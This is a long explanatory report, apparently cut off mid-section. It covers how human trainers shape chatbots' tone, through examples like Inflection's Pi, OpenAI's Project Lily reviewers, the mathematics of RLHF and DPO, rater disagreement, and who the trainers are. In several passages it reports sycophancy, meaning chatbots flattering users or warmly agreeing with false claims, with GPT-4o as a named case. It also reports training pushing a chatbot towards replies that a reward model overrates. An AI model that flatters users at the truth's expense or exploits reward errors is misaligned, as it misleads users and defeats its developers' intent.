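# Human trainers who shape how chatbots talk, and whether behavioural analysis can replace them

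## What human trainers add to a chatbot

Companies that build chatbots pay people to write, compare, rate and criticise the chatbots' replies. Companies call them raters, annotators, tutors or teachers; this report calls them all trainers. Trainers work partly on a chatbot's manner, meaning the tone, warmth, humour, tact and readiness to agree in its replies, as distinct from their factual accuracy. Manual tuning means changing a chatbot's manner through trainers' examples and ratings. It takes many people a long time, so companies have reason to look for automatic substitutes.

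Pi, a chatbot that the startup Inflection AI launched in May 2023, is an early case of large-scale manual tuning. Erin Griffith of the New York Times reported, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Inflection had hired around 600 part-time "teachers" over the preceding year, including therapists, to make Pi more sensitive, more factually accurate and, when appropriate, more light-hearted.

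The resulting manner was easy to recognise. When Kahn told Pi about his deadlines, it replied "Yikes! Deadlines can be so stressful", asked what they were and offered to help him plan (*DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, 2023). Mustafa Suleyman, then Inflection's chief executive, described the pattern to Kahn as a general supportive line, then some reflecting back of what the user had written, then usually a question. Replies were short, partly because a short reply has less room to go wrong. In *The First Release of a Kind and Supportive Companion*, Inflection AI promised a chatbot that was playful, succinct and on the user's side.

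According to Fortune (2024), Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 but was moving away from the consumer version of Pi within a year of launching it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and, as Britain's competition regulator (the CMA) understood it, almost all of Inflection's team. The CMA treated the deal as a merger and cleared it that September. Reuters' *UK clears Microsoft's partnership with Inflection AI* (2024) reports the regulator's remark that Inflection, unlike its rivals, had failed to significantly grow or keep its chatbot users. Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) reports that the company announced a limit on free use. In Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), Suleyman's successor, Sean White, denied that Microsoft had acquired anything beyond a licence. He said business customers wanted Pi's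 conversational skill, which he attributed to a "unique data set built over two years". Presumably the teachers' work makes up a good part of that data. Pi still runs, and in July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) announced a companion product, Pi Journeys.

Pi's user numbers are not good evidence of how well its teachers trained it. Pi did not write code, essays or marketing plans, so someone who left it for ChatGPT may have liked how it talked but needed a spreadsheet formula.

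### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

*How we teach AI models*, an introductory essay, divides the making of a chatbot into three stages, and the way it talks is shaped mostly in the last two. In the first stage, a model reads an enormous library of text and learns to predict what comes next. According to the essay, the resulting model may know a great deal but "doesn't feel great to talk to".

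The text a model is trained on includes condolence letters, legal notices, forum quarrels and stand-up routines, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue each of them in its own style. Learning to do this doesn't settle which style the model should use to answer a stranger who types that they have had a bad day.

In the next stage, trainers write the kind of replies the company wants, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. This narrows the range of voices considerably, but trainers can write only a limited number of examples, and imitating good replies does not teach the model which of two passable replies is better.

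The third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), supplies that comparison. The model produces several replies to the same message, and a trainer picks the best one. Suppose a user writes that they have three deadlines tomorrow. One reply lists ten productivity tips; another sympathises in a sentence and asks which deadline is most urgent. A trainer at a company like Inflection would probably pick the second. The company uses a large number of these choices to build a reward model, a second model that scores any reply, and then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The trainers' choices therefore affect the chatbot's later conversations, most of which the trainers never see.

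Suleyman outlined Inflection's version on a podcast by Greylock, the venture firm that incubated the company. The developers showed Pi good and bad examples of behaviour, some from people and some from other versions of the AI, and side-by-side comparisons of two, three or four replies to a question. They did this tens of thousands of times, in some cases millions. He was answering a question about safety, though the same procedure can shape tone. He also said the company paid close attention to how users interacted with Pi. So trainers, AI systems and users all had some part in the 2023 product, but he did not say how much each contributed.

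### Manner and correctness

Two of the three aims Inflection set its teachers concern manner, and the third is factual accuracy. Pi could have a good manner and still make factual errors in the same conversation. When Griffith tried to pick fights with it, it mostly responded kindly. It also "hallucinated" a few times, attributing opinions to her that she had never expressed, and apologised promptly when she objected.

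Correctness is also easier to check. A trainer can compare a date with a record, but no record shows whether a joke was welcome, and the answer may change with the situation. In *A Preliminary Study of Emotional Preferences for Chatbot Support Across Life Scenarios*, Huang, Xu and Hong asked 51 people to evaluate replies at three levels of emotion across twelve everyday scenarios. Participants often valued deep empathy but preferred moderation in certain scenarios. The sample was small, so the details matter less than the general finding that no single level of emotion suited every scenario.

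A chatbot's manner can still lead it into factual mistakes, as when a user states something false and the chatbot warmly agrees. This is usually called sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth or of the users' own interests.

### Writing the lines by hand

Before language models, a developer could write out a chatbot's personality by hand. Steve Worswick spent more than 15 years doing this for Mitsuku, also known as Kuki. *How Human Can You Make a Chatbot?* (Link, 2020) reports that Mitsuku five times won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-like chatbot.

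Mitsuku works by pattern matching. It splits a sentence such as "I like tea" into a core ("I like") and a wild card ("tea"), and stores the wild card. If the user later asks what they like, the program can fill in the answer, and an author can write a follow-up that asks tea drinkers what kind they like. Worswick put his own taste for kebabs into the bot, along with a prank in which Mitsuku invited users to type "delete" to erase it. People then emailed to report it as a security flaw.

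Writing a chatbot's lines by hand makes it more consistent, and the writer can find and change any line without affecting the rest. Travis Nelson, head of product at Pandorabots, the company behind Mitsuku, told Link that rival bots from Google and Facebook, which had learned from huge collections of online conversation, would answer the same question differently each time and had no stable personality. Nelson was selling the hand-written alternative, and Link cites reporting that Facebook did train its bot for empathy and personality. Still, the inconsistency he described is roughly what one would expect from a model that learned its manner mainly from other people's conversations.

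The method can't cover every conversation, because conversations that begin alike soon diverge, and an author can write a good reply only for a situation they have thought of. When Pandorabots worked with a retailer on a shopping bot for Facebook Messenger, customers started writing to it about their bodies. Nelson says a bot must not, for example, apologise for being unable to respond and then offer to sell them jeans.

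Unlike Worswick's line, a trainer's example makes many related replies more likely, including replies to messages that nobody foresaw. But the trainer loses exact control, because there is no line to look up and correct, and making the chatbot warmer in one kind of conversation may alter others that no trainer has looked at. The underlying writing skill may still carry over to training. Nelson had noticed that the people who succeeded at writing for bots had often written dialogue for television or film.

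### More personality can be worse

*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025), a Northeastern University study for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, tested how warm and lively users want a chatbot to be. In the study, 150 American adults each spent up to ten minutes planning a one-day trip to New York with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fifty people used each of three versions, which were set low, medium or high on all of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). The news site Infobae described how the versions answered the same question about culture in Manhattan. The low version gave a bare list, the medium one added context and a measured invitation to go further, and the high one exclaimed over a "cultural playground".

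Participants then rated the chatbot on perceived intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, trust, likeability and their intention to adopt it. The medium version scored higher than the low one on all six. It scored higher than the high version on two, with median ratings of 4.6 against 4.0 for intelligence and 4.8 against 4.3 for likeability, both on five-point scales. Rahman and Desai claim in their abstract that the medium version significantly outperformed both extremes on all the measures, but their own pairwise tests support this only for the low version. The comments help to explain the two differences from the high version. One participant called the high version exhausting, "like a teenage cheerleader", and thought it made the AI less credible.

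The experiment changed all five traits together, so it cannot show which of them people disliked, although the news account from Northeastern University (2026) singles out openness and extraversion. The low version is also hard to compare with the others because it was designed to be careless and anxious as well as reserved. The task was planning a day trip, and people may want something different from a chatbot after a bereavement. Huang and colleagues often found a preference for deep empathy, which suggests that they do. The study does support a narrower conclusion, that on a practical task, adding a lot of personality made people like the chatbot somewhat less and think it somewhat less intelligent.

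People whose traits resembled the chatbot's also tended to rate it higher, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30, but most of these fell below statistical significance once Rahman and Desai controlled for which version each person had used.

The researchers produced these three manners with written instructions, without any ratings from trainers. The instructions paired a description of each trait level with directions about wording and tone. To check them, the researchers gave the chatbot personality questionnaires under all 243 combinations of the five traits and three levels. The score for a trait landed in the intended band in 92.3% of cases, and every miss came from a trait set to medium, the level people liked best. The misses were small, at most half a point on a five-point scale, and a questionnaire is an imperfect guide to how a chatbot sounds in conversation.

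### Four jobs, and two ways to automate them

What trainers do for manner comes to four jobs: setting the standard, writing examples, judging replies, and noticing faults that nobody had listed.

Management sets some of the standard. Suleyman ruled out romantic conversations with Pi and wanted its style to stay fairly constant instead of mirroring each user. But an instruction to be light-hearted "when appropriate" leaves open when a joke is appropriate, and teachers helped decide that each time they approved or rejected one. Teachers write examples for the imitation stage and judge replies for RLHF, and these jobs are the easiest to count and pay for.

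Noticing faults that aren't on a list is harder to schedule. During Griffith's weekend with Pi, for example, each balanced, kindly reply would probably have passed a check for kindness, but over many hours she tired of the balance and found that a lot of the comments used many words to say nothing. A trainer who rates one reply at a time could miss that as easily as a machine could.

One way to automate the work is to learn from users' behavioural signals, which are logged actions that may show what a user thought of a reply. These include explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and implicit feedback, which the company infers from actions with another purpose, such as rephrasing a question or coming back the next day. Inflection AI's *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* describes the company's millions of users as "real-world test points" for refining its models. The company's 2026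 announcement likewise attributes the fine-tuning of Pi Journeys to research into usage patterns, but the findings it lists are survey answers, which are evidence of what people say they want rather than what they do.

Behavioural signals such as session length need interpreting. Reid Hoffman, another of Inflection's founders, said on the Greylock podcast that encouraging people to spend as much time as possible with Pi could work against them, and that five useful minutes would be fine. But a log of session length can't distinguish a user who got help in five minutes from one who gave up after five.

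In *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, Suleyman said that Pi could detect a user's growing agitation and soften its tone. That adjustment affects the conversation in progress, whereas training on users' behavioural signals can change how the chatbot talks to everyone.

The other way is to use an AI judge, a language model that rates or compares replies by following written instructions. Somebody still has to write the instructions, so the standard comes from a person, at least at first. Language models can also write some of the example replies, as Inflection's did in 2023. Users' behaviour doesn't supply example replies, but it might expose a fault that the instructions don't mention.

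"Behavioural analysis" can mean analysing the chatbot's behaviour or the user's, and Rahman and Desai's paper includes both. They gave the chatbot personality questionnaires to find out what manner it had. They also proposed, but did not test, a design in which the chatbot starts at the medium level and turns its personality up or down in response to users' edits, choices and requests for clarification. This second kind of analysis is the one relevant to the trainers' jobs, because it infers from what users do how a chatbot should reply.

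## How a trainer's rating becomes the chatbot's manner

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, used leaked internal documents to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. The contractors were training ChatGPT to stop presenting itself as a person and to show less sycophancy, a fault that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made notorious.

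Many of the circulating details about the procedure come from other outlets' summaries of the investigation. The summaries agree on the main points, but they are not independent confirmation because they all draw on the same leak and, for pay and working conditions, apparently on a single reviewer.

### One conversation in Project Lily

The real conversations are private, so this one is invented. A user has scorched the sauce for a dinner with her in-laws, who arrive in an hour. She asks ChatGPT whether she can save it and adds that she feels like an idiot.

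A Project Lily reviewer opening the chat sees no username, but a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user appears above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). *Inside Project Lily* (IBTimes Australia) reports that the reviewer summarises what the user was trying to accomplish, then criticises several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven. The order is presumably deliberate, since a reviewer who has just written "wants to rescue dinner, is embarrassed" is less likely to give a high mark to a charming reply that doesn't address the sauce.

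Suppose there are two replies. Reply A offers one sentence of sympathy and tells her to pour the sauce into a clean pan without scraping the bottom. Reply B gives the same instruction but opens by praising her courage in asking, uses four emojis and recommends a pinch of sugar with the words "as a chef, I like to...".

Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists that last phrase as forbidden, along with "I know what that's like". "I found some information" is allowed, because a chatbot can look things up but has never burnt a sauce. Reviewers also check whether a reply answers the question and whether it overuses emojis, flattery, patronising tones or "AI-speak", the stock phrasing that people associate with chatbots. IBTimes Australia describes the goal as more restrained and professional language. Reply B therefore loses marks on several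 counts, even though its cooking advice is about as good as A's. The reviewer might give A a 6 and B a 3.

Project Lily's reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware, which infers that other teams handle it. The reviewers are therefore tuning almost nothing but the chatbot's manner. A reply with a pleasant, restrained tone and a subtly wrong instruction could get a 6, so the ratings are safe to use only alongside some other check on correctness.

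Some of the reviewers' checks hardly need a person. A short program can count emojis and flag phrases such as "as a chef". But it can't tell whether a reply patronises its reader or whether emojis suit the conversation.

The reviewer who spoke to 404 Media called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. The reviewer was paid more than $50 an hour. IBTimes Australia adds that Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the reviewers and that Mercor, an AI-training company, processes the payments. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, this reviewer lives in North America and earns noticeably more than the average for similar content-moderation work. Reviewers elsewhere may be paid differently. The Insider also notes that the material does not identify which model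 the ratings train, so nobody outside OpenAI can trace a particular change in ChatGPT's tone to Project Lily.

### Other ways to collect a judgement

The example replies that trainers write for the imitation stage show the model a lot about manner, such as how long to express sympathy and whether to do so before or after giving instructions. But each reply takes a skilled person several minutes to write, and the model gets no examples of what to avoid.

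Choosing between two replies is much quicker than writing one, and it suits people who can recognise a tactful reply but could not write it themselves. Trainers can also rank a larger set, which yields more comparisons per reply read. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a published sample of the instructions for such a task, are meant to find out which type of responses people prefer, and why. Under *Project Omni*, a set of labelling instructions for a conversational AI, trainers instead make the "correct selection" for each of several labels, each with its own guidelines. They do this after reading a description of the AI's personality, the user's first message and two responses.

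Rating by personal taste and rating by a company's guidelines are different jobs, even if the screen looks the same. A trainer who likes emojis should vote for them under Mercor's stated purpose but mark them down under guidelines like Project Lily's. The resulting data records the trainer's taste in the first case and the company's rules, as the trainer understood them, in the second. People often describe RLHF as learning "human preferences", which obscures this difference.

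A checklist relies on rules more than any other rating method. It splits a judgement into separate questions, such as whether the reply answers what the user asked, whether it flatters and whether it claims human experience. A developer can see from the answers why a reply failed, and can later change the weight of one item without collecting all the ratings again. However, a reply may pass every item and still be tiresome, as Griffith found over her weekend with Pi.

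OpenAI has not said publicly how it processes Project Lily's one-to-seven ratings. A common approach is to turn ratings into comparisons, so that a 6 for one reply and a 3 for another become "A beats B". This helps because one trainer's 5 may be another's 6, but both can agree on which of two replies is better. The conversion loses the size of the difference, since a 6 against a 5 also becomes "A beats B". Meta's developers kept some of this information when they trained Llama 2 in 2023. They asked trainers how much better the preferred reply was, and required a wider gap between the two replies' scores when the trainer answered "significantly better".

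### From choices to scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that produces a single number, the score. The score has no natural unit. It gets its meaning from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If the two replies have scores rA and rB, then:

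P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives the restrained reply about the sauce a score of 1.2 and the effusive one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the model predicts a probability of 1/1.45, or 69%, that a trainer will prefer the restrained reply. Equal scores would give 50%. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, because only the difference between them matters.

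Fitting the reward model means making the trainers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the developers compute a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the trainer made:

loss = −ln P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

The reviewer chose A, so the loss is −ln(0.69), or 0.37. If the reviewer had chosen B, which the model gave a probability of 0.31, the loss would have been 1.17. The fitting procedure adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

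The more surprising a comparison is, the more it changes the scores. Here the vote for A widens the gap between them with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.69, or 0.31. A vote for B would have narrowed the gap with a strength proportional to 0.69, more than twice as much. Once the model confidently predicts that trainers will reject "as a chef", another rejection of the phrase barely changes the scores.

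The model computes every reply's score from the same weights, so a trainer's vote against a reply containing "as a chef" can also lower the score of a reply no trainer has seen, such as one containing "as a mother of two".

A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson. Reply B was effusive, but it was also longer than A. If effusive replies in the data are usually longer, the comparisons alone can't show whether trainers dislike flattery or length. The reviewer's written criticism would show which, but the formula uses only the choice. To use the criticism, a company would need another method, such as having someone read it and collect new pairs in which the flattering reply is the shorter one.

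### Training the chatbot on the scores

Once the reward model is ready, the rest of RLHF can run without trainers. The chatbot writes replies to a large stock of messages, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes replies that score better than expected more probable.

If the developers did nothing else, this training would tend to go wrong. The reward model learned from replies that trainers compared, so its scores for very different replies are guesses. Training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, including those the reward model has overrated. If trainers tended to prefer replies with a sentence of sympathy, the chatbot might end up offering sympathy to someone who wants to sort a spreadsheet.

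Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, usually the model as it stood after the imitation stage. Let p be the probability that the chatbot now gives to a reply, and q the probability that the starting model gave to it. The quantity that training tries to make large, on average, is:

r − β × ln(p/q)

β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a reply has a score of 2.0, and training has made it a hundred times more probable. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, which reduces the score to 1.54. Another hundredfold increase, if possible, would add another 0.46 to the penalty. The average of ln(p/q) over the chatbot's replies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

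The larger β is, the closer the chatbot's manner stays to the examples that trainers wrote, and the less the comparisons reshape it. So whoever sets β, normally an engineer, is making a decision about the chatbot's manner.

Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave out the separate reward model. Their method, usually shortened to DPO, starts from a known mathematical fact. If training with the penalty worked perfectly, the final probability of each reply would be proportional to q × exp(r/β). Rearranging this gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

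r = β × ln(p/q) + a constant

The constant depends on the user's message but not on the reply. In a comparison between two replies to the same message it appears on both sides and cancels out. The difference in scores, rA − rB, is then:

β × (ln(pA/qA) − ln(pB/qB))

Developers put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimise the same loss as before, but now they adjust the chatbot itself. At the start, p equals q for both replies, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If a few steps of training double the probability of the restrained reply and halve that of the effusive one, the two logarithms become 0.69 and −0.69, which differ by 1.39. With β at 0.1, the predicted probability rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63.

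DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, and in the 2023 experiments it did about as well or better at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single messages. Those experiments used models that are small by current standards. For shaping manner, DPO's main disadvantage is that the basic version learns only from pairs of replies already in the data. If the chatbot picks up a new habit during training, such as ending every reply with a question, no trainer has compared replies with and without it. A separate reward model would score the new habit, though not necessarily well. Developers who use DPO can address this by having trainers compare the chatbot's latest replies, then training it again on those comparisons.

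### How often trainers agree

All of this treats "A is preferred" as a fact about the two replies. In practice another trainer might have picked B.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who wrote example replies and ranked between four and nine model replies at a time. Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time.

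Two people who chose between two replies by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so an agreement rate of 72.6% is a bit less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If every trainer had the same chance of picking the more popular reply in every pair, that rate would imply a chance of about 84%, or roughly one dissenting vote in six. In practice, some pairs are obvious and others are close to a toss-up.

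The reward models predicted a trainer's choices about as well as a fellow trainer would. Their accuracy was 72.4% for trainers in the group they had learned from and 69.6% for trainers outside it. Trainers disagree so often that a reward model can't predict one person's vote much more accurately than this, so an accuracy in the low seventies doesn't by itself mean that the model is poor.

InstructGPT's figures concern overall quality, which mixes manner with correctness and with following instructions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks at empathy specifically. Experts and crowdworkers annotated 200 conversations in which one person shares a personal problem and another offers support, using four frameworks for describing empathy. The experts generally agreed well, but their agreement varied with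 how clear, complex and subjective each component of a framework was. The crowdworkers were less reliable. A single agreement rate for "empathy" would hide most of these differences, and a company could probably raise its own rate just by asking narrower questions.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain why annotators disagree about style. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined data in which several people had compared the same pair of replies, and sorted the disagreements by cause. Most came from causes such as vague requests or differences in the replies' style. Annotators who disagree for those reasons may each be right about what they would want.

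### What disagreement does to the scores

In the burnt sauce example, a third reply, C, gives the same advice as A and adds a joke about having the fire brigade's number ready. Ten trainers compare A with C. Seven prefer A, and three prefer C for its joke. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a trainer prefers A is 70%, which requires A's score to exceed C's by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

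If they had split five to five, the best gap would have been zero, which is also what the reward model would learn for two replies that nobody could tell apart. So a joke that half the trainers love and half find callous gets the same score as a reply that provokes no reaction. The score reflects the average and doesn't show that people felt strongly in opposite directions.

Careless voting does less harm. Suppose 90% of attentive trainers would choose A, but one vote in five is a random click. A then gets 82% of the votes, and the best-fitting gap between the reward scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.5, with A still ahead. With enough comparisons, random errors narrow the gaps between the reward model's scores without changing its ranking. With only a few, they can reverse the ranking by chance.

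A real split in taste is more serious, because the next stage of training exaggerates it. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and C, perfect training with β at 1 would produce them in the ratio 7 to 3, the same as the trainers' votes. With β at 0.1, the value in the earlier examples, the ratio would be (7/3) to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1, so users would almost never see the joke that almost a third of the trainers wanted.

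Real training stops well short of this optimum, and the reward model takes in the whole conversation, so it may learn that jokes do better with some users than with others. But training on pooled choices still pushes a chatbot towards the manner that most trainers preferred in each kind of conversation, even where the majority was small. This may partly explain why chatbots so often sound alike and a little bland. Who the trainers are also matters, because a group making up 30% of them can have very little effect on the outcome.

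### Writing the standard down

A company can reduce disagreement by telling trainers what to prefer. In May 2024, OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec, a public statement of how its chatbots should behave (*Large Language Model Spec*, 2024). OpenAI said it intended researchers and data labellers to use the document as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. It had not yet used the draft itself, though parts of it came from documentation it had already used for RLHF.

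It is not public whether Project Lily's reviewers work from the Model Spec itself, but the aims overlap a good deal. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told ChatGPT to sound by default "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend", and to avoid patronising language and unprompted personal comments. It also told the chatbot to show frank, genuine friendliness without becoming saccharine or lapsing into "therapy speak".

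Adjectives like these leave plenty of room for two trainers to disagree. Much of the practical guidance is in the examples, which are in effect comparisons with the answers filled in. They pair a user's message with replies that follow or break the guidelines, and briefly explain why. In one, a user dreads Monday. The approved reply sympathises, suggests looking forward to a good coffee or a playlist, and asks whether anything in the week appeals. The two rejected replies also sympathise, suggest small treats and ask about the week, but one is marked as hyperbolic and the other as not subtle. One reason for using examples, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that tone and style can be difficult to convey in prose.

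In another pair of Model Spec examples, the right reply depends on how the user writes. If the user writes "Hello.", "Hello! How can I assist you today?" complies and "Yo!" with a grinning emoji is a violation. If the user writes "yooooooooo", the verdicts are reversed. A rule such as "fewer emojis" is therefore only a default, and a trainer who applied it to every chat would be making mistakes by the Model Spec's standard. For the same reason, a reward model has to score a reply together with the message that prompted it.

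OpenAI formalises this with levels of authority. Implicit cues, such as the user's own tone, can override "guideline" instructions, which include being warm and suitably professional. Only an explicit request can override "user" defaults, which include truthfulness. OpenAI explained in 2026 that a chatbot's honesty "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Because implicit cues can change which tone is appropriate, a trainer has to work out what the user has signalled before rating a reply's tone. Project Lily's summary of what the user wanted probably helps with that.

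Some of the examples still call for fine judgement. When a user says they feel a bit sad and asks how the chatbot is doing, "I'm chugging along as always" complies. A joke that cosmic rays have been flipping the chatbot's bits and getting it down is a violation, because the chatbot is pretending to have feelings. A flat statement that it has no feelings is also a violation, because it is unnatural. A trainer who had just marked down "I know what that's like" could reasonably wonder whether "chugging along" should be marked down too.

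OpenAI considers a rule well written if readers can agree on how it applies. One reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule, though borderline cases may still need judgement. The company also tries to settle conflicts between rules in advance. When warmth conflicts with honesty, for example, the chatbot should be polite but should not tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy. If the user's sauce can't be saved, reply A should say so kindly.

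Clearer rules make trainers agree more often, but that agreement is not evidence that users like the result. If every trainer marks down emojis because the guidelines require it, the agreement rate will be high whatever users think of emojis. A high rate shows that trainers have understood the standard, but the company has to find out some other way whether the standard is good.

### When the standard changes

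OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* help explain the reviewer's complaint about shifting guidelines. They list revisions of the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. ChatGPT's tone changed more often. On 22 January 2026 the company made its default GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational, and on 10 February it made the same model's responses more "measured and grounded". In March it updated its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, twice, first to cut needless caveats and overly declarative phrasing and then to cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In May GPT-5.5 Instant became more natural in everyday conversation and used fewer bullet points.

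A conversational tone and a measured one aren't strictly opposites, but a trainer who had to reward more of the first in January and more of the second in February could easily feel that the instructions contradicted each other. None of this proves that Project Lily's guidelines followed the product, but it would be odd if the product had not influenced them. Frequent revision isn't new, since OpenAI also revised its instructions to the InstructGPT contractors during that project.

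Changing the guidelines also makes a company's existing ratings less useful. Suppose trainers compare a chatty reply with a restrained one 1,000 times under the old guidelines and choose the chatty one 80% of the time. After a revision, trainers make another 1,000 comparisons and choose the restrained one 80% of the time. The pooled data is now split 50–50. A reward model trained on it, with no record of which guidelines applied, will give the two replies equal scores, even though trainers had a clear preference under each set of guidelines.

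The company can discard the old comparisons, give them less weight or pay people to redo them. It can also change the chatbot's manner without ratings, by rewriting the "system prompt", the written instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The release notes describe the January 2026 change as an update to the personality system prompt. Rewriting the prompt takes far less work than collecting new comparisons, although someone still has to read the replies and decide whether they sound right.

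## Who the trainers are, and whether their backgrounds change the result

AI companies pay very different rates to the people who decide whether a chatbot sounds right. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that jobs listed by Mercor, the firm that handles Project Lily's payments, average $105 an hour. A psychiatry specialist can earn up to $350, while a "generalist" gets $50. AI companies are also looking for creative writers, improv actors, musicians, litigators and air traffic controllers.

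Much of this work isn't about tone, so the rates don't show what a good ear for tone is worth. The job in the psychiatry listing is to design clinical scenarios and check replies against evidence-based standards, which is largely a test of correctness. Generalists look for errors in AI search output. Robin Palmer, a Hollywood screenwriter who works 30 hours a week through Mercor, checks chatbots' fiction for weak structure and clunky transitions. The improv actors' work probably has more to do with tone. Semafor's *Wanted* reports that Handshake, another recruiter, advertised for "actors, improvisers, and performers" to help language models understand human tone and emotional expression, which matters more now that people talk to chatbots aloud.

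These people become trainers because they need the work as well as because they have the skills. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, professionals facing lay-offs and full-time workers with a side job. Trainers sign non-disclosure agreements, and job postings typically don't name the AI developer, so an outsider can't tell which chatbot a particular screenwriter or psychiatrist has influenced.

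Babel Audio pays strangers to talk to each other. Its job listing *English Conversation Partner for AI Training* offered $17.50 per recorded hour for unscripted 15-minute conversations on a topic the two speakers chose together. Other Babel jobs involve role play. 田 reports in *一小時就賺540元台幣？*, a Taiwanese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, that the company has asked one contributor, who goes by Gina, to play a therapy patient discussing childhood trauma or a past break-up.

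These contributors do a spoken version of the trainers' job of writing examples, rather than judging replies, and Babel grades them on it. They must not swear or sound as if they are reading from a script, and the company assesses their expressiveness, fluency, depth of conversation and pauses. Highload's *IT-компаніям потрібні аудіозаписи ваших розмов з незнайомцями*, which relays the same Bloomberg report, adds that people with higher ratings get more work and can apply for better-paid jobs. That might explain how Gina made over $10,000 in a week of 75 recorded hours, which would have paid about $1,300 at the basic rate. Babel's grading also selects for a certain manner of speaking before any AI company hears the recordings. Someone who hesitates a lot and speaks in a flat voice may be an ordinary conversationalist, but will probably contribute less to the data.

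In China, "AI trainer" has been an official occupation since 2020, and the title covers much more than shaping how chatbots talk. 华龙网's *有大厂开出月薪4万元，AI训练师到底是干什么的？* (2026) profiles a mathematics graduate who trains software to recognise bone-marrow cells. It gives an average advertised salary of 6,479 yuan a month (roughly $900) for data labellers and AI trainers, and mentions a Huawei post at 20,000 to 40,000. Some Chinese firms have advertised for literature and philosophy graduates, presumably for other kinds of training work. A draft occupational standard that the labour ministry published in August 2026 also includes building the personalities of "digital humans".

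A company could call such a workforce diverse in at least three senses: its trainers may come from different professions, live in different countries and speak different languages, or differ in their values and in traits such as age, sex, ethnicity and religion. A workforce that is diverse in one sense may not be diverse in the others. For example, a screenwriter, a psychiatrist and a litigator in Los Angeles might find the same jokes funny, while two generalists on the same street in Delhi might disagree about whether a message of condolence should mention God.

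### How the mix can reverse the result

Suppose 80% of trainers in group A prefer a warm reply to a more restrained one, but only 30% in group B do. These groups are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for therapists and engineers, Brazilians and Italians, or people under and over 45.

If A supplies 70% of the ratings, the warm reply gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%, or 65% of the votes. The score gap that best fits those votes is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 in favour of warmth. Other mixes give other gaps:

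| Group A's share of the ratings | Votes for the warm reply | Fitted score gap (warm minus restrained) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |

A company that recruits mainly from A will train a warm chatbot, while one that recruits mainly from B will train a restrained one, even though the preferences within each group haven't changed. Training exaggerates the difference, as it did with the joke about the fire brigade. On the same assumptions, the warm reply would end up about 490 times as likely as the restrained one under the first mix, and the restrained reply would end up about seven times as likely as the warm one under the last mix.

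The reversal happens only because the two groups have opposite majorities. If 60% of B had preferred the warm reply, every mix of the two groups would have favoured it, and recruitment would have changed only the margin. So it matters how much real groups of trainers differ, and whether their majorities prefer different replies or the same reply by different margins.

### Specialists and lay people

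One of the better comparisons by profession uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged each of 10,000 pairs of replies. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as length or formality. They then checked how often the trainers had chosen that reply.

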